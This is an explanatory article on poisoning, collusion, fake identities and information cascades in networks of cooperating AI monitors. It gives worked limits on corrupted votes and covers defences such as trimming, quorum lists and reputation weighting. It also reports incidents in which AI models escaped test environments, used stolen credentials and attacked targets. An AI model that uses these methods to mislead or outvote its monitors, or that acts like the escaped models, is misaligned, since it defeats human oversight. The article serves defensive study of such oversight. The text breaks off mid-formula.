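# Poisoning and collusion in networks of cooperating AI monitors

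## What cooperating AI monitors share and how a corrupted member does harm

A monitor is a program, today usually an AI model, that watches a computer system or another AI and reports what looks harmful. A company might use one to watch its AI agents, which are AI systems that run code, send email or spend money on their own. The monitor reads an agent's activity log and returns a verdict that a piece of activity is harmful or harmless.

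Each monitor sees only what its owner connects it to. An attacker who takes a little from each of ten companies can look harmless at all ten, and a trick that one company's monitor has caught is still new to the other nine. Operators therefore have good reason to link their monitors and pool what they find, but the same links also carry false reports. Poisoning means putting false alerts, indicators, training data or updates into what the members share. Pooling makes poisoning more useful to an attacker, because one false report that the pool accepts may deceive the monitors at every company instead of just one.

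### What the members send each other

The simplest thing monitors can share is an alert, an unprompted message reporting that the sender has seen something harmful. A monitor can also request verdicts on a case it cannot settle. It describes the case to the others, they answer "harmful" or "harmless", and it combines their answers. Each alert or verdict concerns one case, so a false one damages only the handling of that case unless other members repeat it.

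An indicator is a shareable sign of an attack, such as a file fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents), a web domain or a network address. A detection rule describes a pattern that a program can check for automatically, such as an agent reading a password file and then contacting an unknown server. Once a member has loaded a false indicator or rule, the member's monitor applies it to every later case until someone withdraws it.

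Members can also share a detection model and send each other updates to it. An update is a list of changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Updates are the hardest shared material to inspect. An analyst can look up a suspicious web domain in a minute or two, but will learn almost nothing from a list of parameter changes about which attacks the model will now miss.

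How far a false report travels depends on the layout of the network. In a hub layout, every member sends its reports to a central service, which merges them and sends back the result. The hub can compare reports before passing anything on, but a mistake at the hub reaches everyone. In a peer-to-peer layout, members exchange reports directly. This removes the single point of failure but allows Byzantine faults, in which a member may do anything, including telling different members different things. It also allows a cascade, in which each member adopts a wrong report because others already have. Five members repeating one report look like five independent sightings unless each report carries its provenance, a record of where it originated and which members passed it on.

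In joint training, the layout for sharing model updates, each member trains a copy of the detector on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them into a new common version. The attraction is that members' private data never leaves their own machines, but this also means the coordinator cannot check what data the changes came from. The usual defense is robust aggregation, which combines reports or updates so that a limited number of bad ones cannot move the result far. The textbook example is the median, which hardly moves if one member of ten submits an absurdly large number, whereas the average rises sharply.

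### Ten monitors and one account

Suppose ten companies each run one monitor, and an AI agent has an account that works on all ten companies' services. The monitors vote on whether to block the account, and blocking it takes six votes.

In an invented example, each of ten monitors recognises a harmful agent 70% of the time, wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. The vote then catches 85% of harmful agents and blocks a harmless agent about once in 7,000 cases. If an attacker controls one monitor and makes it always vote "harmless", the network catches 73% of harmful agents. With two such monitors it catches 55%, which is less than one honest monitor would catch alone.

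That is false reassurance, in which bad reports hide harmful activity. Bad reports can also raise false alarms, which block harmless activity. If the attacker's two members always vote "harmful" instead, wrongful blocks rise from one in 7,000 to about one in 200, and the attacker can direct them at a competitor's agent. False alarms tend to come to light because the owner of a blocked account complains, while a missed attack draws no complaint.

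Requiring fewer votes to block an agent reduces one harm but increases the other. If three votes were enough, a few members could no longer shield a harmful agent so easily by staying silent, but any three corrupted members could block any agent they chose. Computer scientists have proved exact limits on how many bad votes such rules can tolerate.

A bad vote can have several causes, which need different remedies. A corrupted monitor sends wrong reports because an attacker has taken it over or because it was hostile from the start. A fooled monitor works as designed but gives a wrong verdict because someone manipulated its input. For instance, the agent under watch might write into its own log that the account's owner has approved a suspicious payment. Expelling the fooled monitor would remove an honest member and leave the trick working on the others. If seven of the ten companies built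 their monitors on the same underlying model, a log entry that deceives one of them will probably deceive the other six as well. This is called correlated failure, where several members are wrong together because of something they share, such as a model or a data source. The arithmetic above assumes that the monitors fail independently. When they don't, most of the benefit of having ten monitors is lost, even if the attacker hasn't corrupted any of them.

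In collusion, two or more members coordinate their reports to mislead the rest. Colluders can vote honestly on a hundred ordinary cases to build a good reputation, then vote falsely together on the one case that matters. In a Sybil attack, a single attacker joins under many fake identities. If joining is free and a simple majority of members decides, the attacker can outvote ten original monitors by registering eleven new ones. Colluders, fake identities and honest monitors with a shared blind spot can all look the same to the other members, because each group agrees on a wrong answer.

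Three defences apply to the example. Trust weighting would weight each monitor's vote by its record, so that one with a history of wrongful blocks might have half a vote. Identity limits would tie each vote to something hard to duplicate, such as a registered company or a cash deposit, so that one attacker could not easily fill eleven seats. Containment would limit the harm from a wrong decision, for example by suspending the account on one service for an hour before the block spreads to all ten, with a tested way to reverse it. Trust weighting and identity limits do little about a blind spot shared by honest, well-established members. Containment still helps in that case, but it slows the response to real attacks.

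### SAFE and the Paris Call

In 2026 companies and governments began planning to pool reports of AI incidents, a more limited step than linking their monitors. The most concrete plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), followed two accidents. As SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Between the two disclosures, Nvidia and a couple of dozen other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which published SAFE on 4 August as a draft for public comment.

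The argument for it is the same as for pooling information in general. According to *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), an announcement from the Linux Foundation, the open-source body that hosts the draft, companies mostly investigate AI incidents internally and keep what they learn to themselves. Outsiders who find a flaw also have trouble spreading the information. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes reporting channels with incompatible categories and different rules on sharing, so reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't help another learn of it sooner.

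SAFE members would have to report when an AI system enters a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that certain near misses would count too, and that incidents would have to be reported even if the environment was believed to be simulated. The first confidential report would be due within four business days, a preliminary public account within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reported a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

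At that pace, SAFE would be an exchange between organisations, with people writing the reports. It could still affect monitors, because the Linux Foundation says that SAFE could publish detection rules and machine-readable policies, which a program can load and apply directly. A member's monitor could then start acting on a rule that originated in another member's incident report. Since SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents, one invented report would probably achieve little. Several invented reports describing the same failure would be more dangerous, so the main concerns here are collusion and fake identities.

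How SAFE would check the reports it receives is therefore important. The Linux Foundation's announcement sets out six principles for the draft, covering confidential reporting, prompt notification, blame-free analysis, reviews of the whole system, evidence-based guidance and independent governance. None of them provides a procedure for vetting senders or testing whether a report is true. The closest provision is the duty to preserve evidence. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, tool calls, logs, software versions, credentials, approval records and a full timeline among the items that members might keep. An analyst could test a report against these records and would catch a careless fabrication.

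Incident reports can be hard to verify because the company that files them may also control the evidence. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and he compared the harness, the software around a model that has access to everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Unlike a flight recorder, which an airline cannot easily rewrite, a company's agent logs may sit on servers that the company controls, or that an intruder controls after a breach. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that near misses would be the most valuable reports, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. He is probably right, but near misses are also harder to verify than completed breaches, because a failed probe may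 leave only the reporter's word and no victim to confirm it.

If confidentiality hides the sender's name from other members, they cannot weigh a report by the sender's record, so any trust weighting has to happen inside SAFE. Axios notes that the draft offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, which gives them a reason to stay silent. If they leave out their most embarrassing incidents, the shared pool tends to be falsely reassuring even when no one sends a false report.

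SAFE was not operating in early September 2026. Virtualization & Cloud Review still called it a proposal on 2 September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, and the alliance's site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as a current request for comments. SAFE seems not to have launched since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when the draft appeared, and two of them had had accidents just before then.

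Both did sign the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, a declaration by governments and AI companies. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes rapid alert systems as essential to prevent "cascading systemic risks" and recognises the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents between companies, between governments, and between the two. But the signatories speak only of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope could be. No alert system therefore exists under the Paris Call, and the text contains no rule for checking an alert. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks teeth.

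### How far older systems can stand in

Neither plan has been implemented, so there is no record of how a large network of AI monitors copes with corrupted members, and direct experiments are few. Most of the evidence comes from systems built for other purposes. Cybersecurity is the most obvious source, because defenders there have shared warnings for decades while facing opponents who would like to corrupt them. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), which argues for a joint government and industry centre on AI threats, says that structures for sharing information are more developed for cyberattacks than for biological risks, where government and industry have no established mechanism.

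Antivirus vendors have incentives similar to those of the ten monitors. They are separate companies, some of them rivals, that share samples and verdicts and often act on them automatically. But what they share is much easier to check, because a suspicious file stays the same and any vendor that doubts a verdict can scan it again. In Muncaster's report, Krell describes agent failures as "often behavioral and non-deterministic, with no signature to match". The same agent with the same instructions may misbehave on one run and not on the next, so a member may be unable to confirm another's alert even when the alert was true.

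Networks of intrusion detectors, programs that watch network traffic for signs of attack, are the closest comparison in layout. Researchers have designed networks in which detectors request verdicts from one another and weight the answers by past accuracy, which is almost the same as the ten-monitor example. The comparison is weakest in how members go wrong. A model of such a network may assume that each detector errs independently at its own rate, but that assumption fails for AI monitors that share an underlying model.

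Groups of language-model agents are the closest match for the monitors themselves. Unlike classic intrusion detectors, these agents read text, can be persuaded by a well-written falsehood, and may give way to a confident majority. However, most experiments on them involve a handful of agents doing general tasks such as answering questions, with no attacker who keeps returning with better methods. The evidence on detectors that several parties train together applies fairly directly where monitors share model updates, but hardly at all where they share only alerts.

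A result about counting votes, or about how hard it is to create a fake identity, applies to language models as well as antivirus engines if the network meets the result's assumptions. A measured rate of error or deception is specific to the programs tested. An intrusion-detection study can therefore give a fair idea of what a hostile minority could do to a vote of ten AI monitors, but it is a poor guide to how many of the ten a single well-written log entry would fool at once.

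## Mathematical limits on corrupted votes and the spread of false alerts

A majority vote can withstand corrupted members only while honest members outnumber them. With n members, f of them corrupted, this requires n > 2f, so the ten monitors can tolerate four corrupted members but not five. This assumes that every honest member returns the right verdict and that a trusted counter, such as an honest hub, counts each vote once.

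*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) notes that majority voting relies on all the working processors producing the same output. This is a reasonable assumption for fault-tolerant computers, whose processors run the same calculation on the same input. But monitors that each catch 70% of harmful agents don't always agree, so the network's verdicts are useful only if well under half of its monitors are corrupted. Two corrupted monitors voting "harmless" cut the share of harmful agents the network catches from 85% to 55%. Three cut it to 33%, and four to 12%. If the four vote "harmful" instead, the network wrongly blocks about one harmless agent in nine.

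Lamport and colleagues argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal members are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. That is reasonable for generals choosing between attack and retreat. But whether an agent is stealing data is a question of fact, so one of the verdicts is wrong. Well-disguised attacks are the most likely to divide honest monitors, which is when a few corrupted monitors can decide the outcome.

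### Agreement without a trusted counter

In a peer-to-peer network, each member counts the votes separately. A corrupted member can send "harmful" to one honest member and "harmless" to another, which can lead the first to block the account while the second leaves it open. If messages are unsigned, preventing this requires n > 3f, which lowers the limit on corrupted monitors from four to three in a network of ten.

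Lamport and colleagues explain the limit with three generals, one of whom may be a traitor. The same argument applies to three monitors, A, B and C. A sends its verdict to B and C, who compare what they received before recording it. If B and C are both honest, they must record the same verdict for A. If A is honest, any honest recipient must record the verdict A sent.

Suppose B receives "harmful" from A and then hears from C that A had sent "harmless". C may be corrupted and misquoting an honest A, in which case B must record "harmful". Or A may be corrupted and have told B and C different things. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must record "harmful" in both. But if A is corrupted, C has received "harmless" from A and hears from B that A had sent "harmful". By the same reasoning, C must record "harmless", so B and C record different verdicts even though both are honest.

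The result is correct, but the paper warns readers to be very suspicious of such informal reasoning because its authors had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Engineers had generally assumed that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that inconsistent messages defeat any such design.

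The limit for larger networks follows from the limit for three monitors. Suppose a procedure let nine monitors reach agreement even when three of them were corrupted. Three computers could each run three of the monitors, so one corrupted computer would corrupt at most three. The other six would still agree, and so would the two honest computers running them. But three computers cannot guarantee agreement when one is corrupted, so no such procedure exists.

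Adding a fourth monitor, D, makes agreement possible. A sends its verdict to B, C and D, each passes what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three versions it now holds. If D is corrupted, B and C each have two true copies and one false one. If A is corrupted, B, C and D all hold the same three versions and so reach the same result. Tolerating more corrupted members takes more layers of relaying, in which members report what others said that others had said, and the number of messages grows quickly. For ten monitors, three of them corrupted, the original procedure needs 3,609 messages to agree on a single member's verdict.

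Sharing scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts doesn't avoid the problem. Lamport and colleagues prove that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another still need more than two-thirds of them to be loyal.

Signatures help because C can't misquote A if it has to show A's signature on whatever it claims A sent. If A signs two conflicting verdicts, the signatures reveal the conflict. Honest members can then agree on what everyone sent, however many of the others are corrupted. They still need a majority to outvote false verdicts, so the limit for ten monitors returns to four corrupted members. Pease and colleagues likewise found that, with signatures, tolerating f faults requires 2f + 1 members.

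These proofs also assume that every message between honest members arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a member can notice when a message is missing. In a real network, members can use time limits to approximate noticing missing messages, but they may mistake a slow monitor for a corrupted one. Knowing who sent a message is harder when one attacker can hold several signing keys under fake identities, and a valid signature doesn't prove that a verdict is true.

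### When ten votes are worth fewer than three

All these limits count corrupted members. A short calculation gives an idea of how much correlated failure costs a network that has none.

Take a set of harmless cases on which every monitor has the same error rate. Let r be the correlation between any two monitors' errors. It is 0 if knowing that one monitor is wrong is no help in guessing whether another is, and 1 if they are always wrong together. Let v be the variance of one monitor's error, a measure of how much it scatters. The average of n independent verdicts has variance v/n. With correlation, every pair of monitors adds a shared part that doesn't cancel out, and the variance of the average becomes

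(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

An average of m independent verdicts has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten monitors with r = 0.3 are therefore equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. Recruiting more companies hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent monitors, m, can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

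| Correlation between errors | Effective votes, 10 monitors | Effective votes, 100 monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives the spread of an average, but how often a majority is wrong depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose all ten monitors repeat their common model's verdict in 30% of cases and judge independently in the rest. The pairwise correlation is then 0.3. The network still catches about 80% of harmful agents, compared with 85% under full independence, but wrongful blocks rise from one in 7,000 to about one in 33. This is because a mistake by the common model produces ten false alarms at once, while independent monitors almost never produce the six needed for a majority.

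The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. An operator could estimate the real value by running all the monitors on old cases with known answers and measuring the correlation separately for harmful and harmless cases, so that agreement on the truth doesn't count. The estimate would probably be too low for judging an attack, because old cases are mostly ordinary, while an attacker searches for a log entry that fools a model the monitors share.

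### Counting shared causes

A voting rule can take known shared weaknesses into account. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) shows how to do this for groups of servers that store copies of the same data. The designer lists the sets of servers that might be faulty at the same time, rather than assuming a maximum number of faulty servers. This list is called a fail-prone system. Servers in the same place, under the same administrator or on the same hardware and software could form one set. The method assumes that all the faulty servers fall within one of the listed sets. Someone reading the data accepts an answer only if the servers that gave it don't all fit inside a single listed set, because then at least one of them must be sound.

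In the earlier case, seven of the ten monitors share a model. Suppose the other three each run a different model. If an agent's log entry causes the shared model to misclassify it as harmless, seven monitors vote "harmless" and at most three vote "harmful", so a majority vote with one vote per monitor always lets the agent through.

The next step is to list the sets of monitors that may fail together: the seven that share the common model and, to allow for break-ins, every pair of monitors. The seven "harmless" votes all come from one listed set, so they can't decide the outcome. If the other three monitors all vote "harmful", the network blocks the agent, because no listed set contains all three. If an attacker instead takes over any two monitors, those two form a listed pair, and the other eight prevail.

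The method works as long as no two listed sets cover the whole network between them, which is the rule n > 2f restated for sets. Here, the set of seven and a listed pair cover at most nine of the ten monitors. If an eighth company adopted the common model, the remaining two would be a listed pair, and a split of eight votes against two could mean either a fooled model or two break-ins. The list also doesn't allow for both problems at once. If an attacker fools the common model and takes over one of the other three monitors, the result is eight false votes, and no listed set contains all eight monitors.

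The example also depends on the three independent monitors being right. If each catches only 70% of harmful agents, all three will flag this one 34% of the time. That is much better than never, but the condition that "at least one of them must be sound" guarantees less for monitors than for data servers, which either hold the right value or don't, because a sound monitor can still make a mistake.

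Malkhi and Reiter's problem requires larger margins because they set no limit on how late a message can be. A reader can't tell a slow server from one that is refusing to answer, so it must rely on answers from part of the group. Tolerating any f faulty servers out of n then requires n > 4f, or n > 3f if the data carry signatures that no server can forge. Ten servers can therefore tolerate two faulty ones without signatures and three with them. Monitors that can't rely on prompt replies will probably need similarly larger margins.

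Whoever holds the list also knows which combinations of failures the network can't tolerate. Malkhi and Reiter describe a variant that keeps the list from the readers, who take the most common answer, but it needs n ≥ 5f. For AI monitors, drawing up a correct list may be the harder part. An operator can miss shared causes of failure because two products with different names can run on the same underlying model, and a supplier can change the model behind a product without its customers noticing.

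### Members who average one another's scores

Some networks use repeated averaging instead of a single vote. Each member holds a score, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and repeatedly replaces it with an average of its own score and its neighbours'. This is the DeGroot model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls it influential in the study of social networks. If every member follows the rule and the network is connected, the scores converge.

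A single monitor that never updates its score can pull all the others to that score. Suppose nine honest monitors start at 0.9 and one corrupted monitor stays at 0, with all ten connected. Each round, every honest monitor replaces its score with the average of all ten, which lowers it by a tenth. After six rounds the honest scores are 0.48, and a network that blocks at 0.5 would no longer block the agent. After twenty rounds they are about 0.1. With 99 honest monitors, the scores take 59 rounds to fall below 0.5, but they still approach 0. The corrupted monitor doesn't have to send an extreme score or contradict itself, because keeping its score fixed while the others average is enough.

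*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a simple defence. Each member discards up to F of the highest scores above its own and up to F of the lowest scores below it, where F is the number of corrupted members it wants to withstand. It then averages the remaining scores, including its own. With F = 1 in the ten-monitor example, every honest member discards the 0 and stays at 0.9. Members don't need to know which one is corrupted or how the rest of the network is connected.

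Trimming can also discard information the network needs. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four. Each member is linked to everyone else in its own group and to exactly two members of the other. The network is well connected by the usual measure, since an attacker would have to remove five members to split it. But if one group starts at 0.9, the other starts at 0.1, and F = 2, each member sees two scores from the other group and discards both as extremes. The scores never change, even though nobody is corrupted.

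For trimming to work, members need enough direct links outside their own group. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside it. The exact requirement is somewhat stricter when F corrupted members send everyone the same false score. For every such pair of groups, either every member of one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside it, or the two groups together contain at least F + 1 members with that many neighbours outside their own group. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that trimming brings the honest members to agreement if the network meets this condition, and that it can fail otherwise.

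If all ten monitors are connected to one another, the condition allows F = 4, the same limit as for votes. If corrupted members can also send different scores to different neighbours, the honest members' part of the network must be (F + 1)-robust by itself. This lowers the limit to three, which is also the limit for votes in that case.

Checking whether a sparser network meets the condition requires examining every pair of groups, and LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method for this. They do show how to add members safely. A network that meets the condition for F will still meet it after a new member joins with incoming links from at least 2F + 1 existing members. For example, a new member joining a network built to withstand two corrupted members would have incoming links from at least five existing members.

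In a simulation of 14 members using plain averaging, one corrupted member pulled the scores outside the range of the honest members' starting scores. Trimming kept the scores inside that range, and the honest members still reached agreement, though more slowly, when about half the links dropped out in nine of every ten rounds. Even so, the corrupted member could choose where in the range the others settled by starting at that value and holding it. This is harmless for temperature sensors whose honest readings lie close together. But honest monitors may start anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 on a well-disguised attack, and an attacker who steers them to 0.3 gets what it wants even though the scores stay within the honest range.

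Trimming also works against one of the main reasons for linking monitors. If only one company's monitor has seen the step that reveals an attack, its high score is an outlier, and its neighbours will discard it along with the false scores. An operator could avoid this by having that monitor send its evidence with its score, so the others can check it.

### Members who report in turn

Alerts often arrive one after another, and later members can see what earlier ones decided. An economics paper, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that the prior odds favour A by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private tip, and 99 of the tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first. The second person's tip for B is cancelled out by the first person's choice, so she follows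 the prior odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. The same is true of everyone after that, so all 100 end up at A.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such a chain goes wrong. In a version with AI monitors, harmful and harmless cases are equally common, and the monitors examine the same case in turn. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier verdicts, but not the evidence behind them. If both verdicts seem equally likely to be right, a monitor goes by its own evidence.

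The first monitor reports what its evidence suggests. The second does the same, because a conflicting verdict from the first only creates a tie with its own evidence. If their verdicts match, the third monitor follows them even when its own evidence disagrees, because it is outnumbered two to one. Its verdict adds no information, so the fourth is in the same position, and the cascade continues indefinitely. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third monitor relies on its own evidence, as the first did.

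The first two members are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they split and the process restarts, so the eventual cascade is wrong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. In their 1992 example, Bikhchandani and colleagues had members settle ties by tossing a coin, which raises the figure to about 25%. The increase occurs because the second member sometimes copies the first against its own evidence, and the third mistakes the copy for confirmation.

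The 16% error rate of monitors reporting in turn is better than the 30% of a monitor working alone, but it doesn't improve as the network grows, even from ten monitors to a thousand. If a thousand monitors with independent readings shared that evidence instead of just their verdicts, they would almost never be wrong. Provenance records supply some of that evidence.

An attacker who can report first has a strong position. Suppose the case is harmful and the first verdict is a false "harmless". The next honest monitor has misleading evidence 30% of the time, which immediately starts a wrong cascade. Otherwise its verdict creates a tie, and the process restarts with its usual 16% risk. The total chance of a wrong cascade is about 41%. Two false verdicts at the start make a wrong cascade certain, whatever the network's size. In a simultaneous vote of ten thousand, the same two members would have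 almost no effect. This result assumes that honest monitors treat earlier verdicts as honest. Monitors that suspected the first two could give them less weight, but they would then also learn less from honest early reports.

Banerjee points out that a group might agree in advance to stop its first few deciders from seeing one another's choices. Monitors would do this by submitting their verdicts privately before anyone sees the tally. If two of nine monitors are corrupted and the group votes this way on a harmful agent, the majority is right 65% of the time. If the monitors instead report openly in sequence and the two corrupted ones go first, the majority is never right.

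The order in which members report matters even without an attacker. If the first member's evidence is slightly better than everyone else's, the second defers to it immediately, and the whole network relies on one reading. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some US Navy courts still do something similar. By that logic, the monitor with the best reputation should report last. The review also shows that a member overconfident in its own evidence can help the others, because its verdict still carries information that a more deferential member's would not.

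Monitors that can express degrees of belief are less prone to cascades. If a monitor publishes a score that shifts even slightly with its private evidence, later monitors can infer that evidence. Rounding scores to "harmful" and "harmless" discards this information. The benefit depends on monitors knowing how each score was produced. Simply averaging the scores brings back the problem of the monitor that never updates.

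Cascades are also easy to break because each rests on the evidence of only two members, however many have joined. A single public finding as reliable as one monitor's evidence can be enough to make the next member consult its own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for 75% accurate evidence. Without public findings, the 1,000th member was in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public finding per 1,000 members raised this to 0.86, and ten raised it to 0.98. A network could have an analyst check a few alerts independently and publish the results, but a false finding can break a correct cascade just as easily.

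Real monitors depart from this model in several ways. Harmful cases are usually rare. If only one in a hundred is harmful, evidence that is right 70% of the time raises the probability of harm to just 2.3%, and a monitor designed only to maximize accuracy would report "harmless" whatever it observed. An operator who fears missed attacks more than false alarms would set it to raise an alert at a lower probability. Language models also don't weigh evidence by exact calculation, and experiments are needed to measure how far they defer to earlier verdicts.

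### The head start of a false alert

Cascade models give the chance that members settle on a wrong verdict, but not how quickly they do so. A branching model, which follows an alert from each adopter to the members that adopt it next, gives a rough estimate of how fast the alert spreads.

Suppose that every member that adopts a false alert passes it to five others, each of which has a 50% chance of adopting it. Each adopter then produces 2.5 new ones on average. The first step adds 2.5 members, the second 6.25, the third about 16 and the fourth about 39, for a total of around 64 including the first adopter. The chance that all five recipients of the first alert reject it is one in 32, and the chance that the chain ever dies out by itself is about 4%.

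If each step takes fifteen minutes and an analyst needs an hour to establish that the alert is false, the correction starts four steps behind. If it travels over the same links and half of its recipients accept it, it also grows by a factor of 2.5 per step. It can't catch up while there are new members to reach, because the false alert adds about 39 times as many members at each step as the correction does. A hub that can withdraw an alert everywhere at once would do much better, but about 64 members would already have acted on the alert. If every member may block an account automatically, the harm comes from those 64 actions.

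Slowing the alert can be as useful as speeding up the correction, although it delays true alerts equally. If members wait thirty minutes before passing an alert on, the same hour allows only two steps, and the total is about ten members instead of 64.

Making members harder to convince has a sharper effect, because there is a threshold. With five recipients per adopter, the alert keeps growing if more than one recipient in five adopts it and dies out if fewer do. If one in ten adopts it, a chain ends with two adopters on average, including the first. A quick check by each member before adopting could bring a network below the threshold, but only if the checks fail independently.

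The model assumes that there are always new members to alert. In a network of ten, two steps would reach almost everyone, and recipients would soon hear the same alert from several neighbours. This repetition reduces the number of new adopters per step, but it can also make recipients more likely to adopt the alert if they mistake the copies for independent sightings.

The assumption that half the recipients adopt an alert is also weaker than it sounds, because it can describe two different situations. Each member may be equally likely to accept or reject any given alert. But if all the members run on the same model, half of all alerts may convince everyone and the other half no one. Half the false alerts then stop at the first step, while the others add 5, 25, 125 and 625 members at successive steps. An attacker with a copy of the same model can test different wordings in private and send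 only one that works.

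## Mathematical results on fake identities and reputation

Every limit on corrupted votes assumes that the number of members in a network is known and that each member is a separate party. According to *Distributed Computing Column 43*, early designers could take this for granted because systems such as airline reservation systems were closed, and a machine joined only when an administrator added it. An open network lets anyone join, so one attacker can raise the corrupted share as high as it likes. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) reports that much of the research assumes that honest members don't know the network's size, although they can estimate it.

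If an attacker adds fake monitors to a network of ten honest ones, agreement with unsigned messages requires that fewer than a third of all members are corrupted. The network can therefore tolerate four fakes among fourteen members, but a fifth would bring the corrupted share to exactly a third. Ten fakes can tie any majority vote, and even four make it less reliable. If four fakes always vote "harmless", blocking an agent takes eight votes out of fourteen, all from honest monitors. If each honest monitor catches 70% of harmful agents, the network blocks a harmful agent only 38% of the time, compared with 85% before the fakes joined.

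### How one party passes as many

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that strangers on a network can't prove that they are different parties unless a central authority vouches for them. He distinguished an entity, a party with its own computing resources, from an identity, a name it presents to others. Without an authority, a member can test a stranger directly or rely on other members' reports, but Douceur showed that both methods fail under realistic conditions.

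A direct test has to be a task that one entity couldn't do twice at once. For example, a member might send each stranger a random number and ask for a string that, combined with that number and hashed, gives a result ending in a set number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while checking the answer takes one calculation. But the weakest honest member must be able to solve the puzzle, so an attacker with a hundred times that member's computing power can solve a hundred puzzles and pass as a hundred members. If the tests happen at different times, even that limit disappears, because the attacker can reuse the same computer for each identity.

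Vouching has a similar weakness. Suppose the ten honest monitors accept any applicant that two accepted members vouch for, and vouch only for applicants that pass their own tests. Each monitor tests all its applicants at once, but different monitors test at different times. An attacker with only enough computing power for one identity can therefore pass the tests of monitors A and B under one name, those of C and D under another, and so on, until it has five identities with two honest vouchers each. All ten monitors accept these identities, which can then vouch for as many more as the attacker wants. Requiring four vouchers wouldn't prevent this, because accepted fakes count as vouchers. The first fake would need to pass four honest tests, the second three, the third two and the fourth one, using each monitor once. The four fakes could then vouch for any number of others. Requiring five vouchers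 would limit the attacker to two identities, but every honest newcomer would have to pass five tests.

Douceur concluded that testing works only if all entities have nearly equal resources, all members test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of corrupted members. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. His model also favored the defenders by assuming that every message between honest members arrived within a fixed time.

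The argument is weaker for ten companies that already know one another, because they can check each newcomer's legal identity and have a hub enforce the result, acting as the central authority. Douceur warned that some networks depend on an authority without their designers realising it. One storage system of the time derived identities from internet addresses, and so relied on the bodies that allocate them. A proposed privacy feature for a new version of those addresses would have unintentionally undermined the system's defence.

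*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers either recommended certification or stated the problem without solving it. The survey describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. Douceur's result implies that someone must make sure each entity gets just one certificate, but the survey points out that he gave no method for doing this.

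### Ratings that carry the rater's reputation

A network that can't stop fake identities from joining might still be able to give them little weight. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a way to do this for file-sharing networks, where some members offered fake or damaged files. The method carries over to monitors if they rate one another on whether their past verdicts proved right.

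Member i's raw rating of member j, written s(i,j), is the number of good experiences minus the number of bad ones. The algorithm sets negative ratings to zero and divides the rest by their total:

c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / Σₖ max(s(i,k), 0).

Each member has one unit of trust to distribute, so a colluder can't inflate a partner's score by giving it a million points. The drawback is that a member with a terrible record gets the same zero as one that has just arrived.

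The algorithm then gives every member some starting weight t and updates it repeatedly:

new t(i) = (1 − a) × Σⱼ c(j,i) t(j) + a × p(i).

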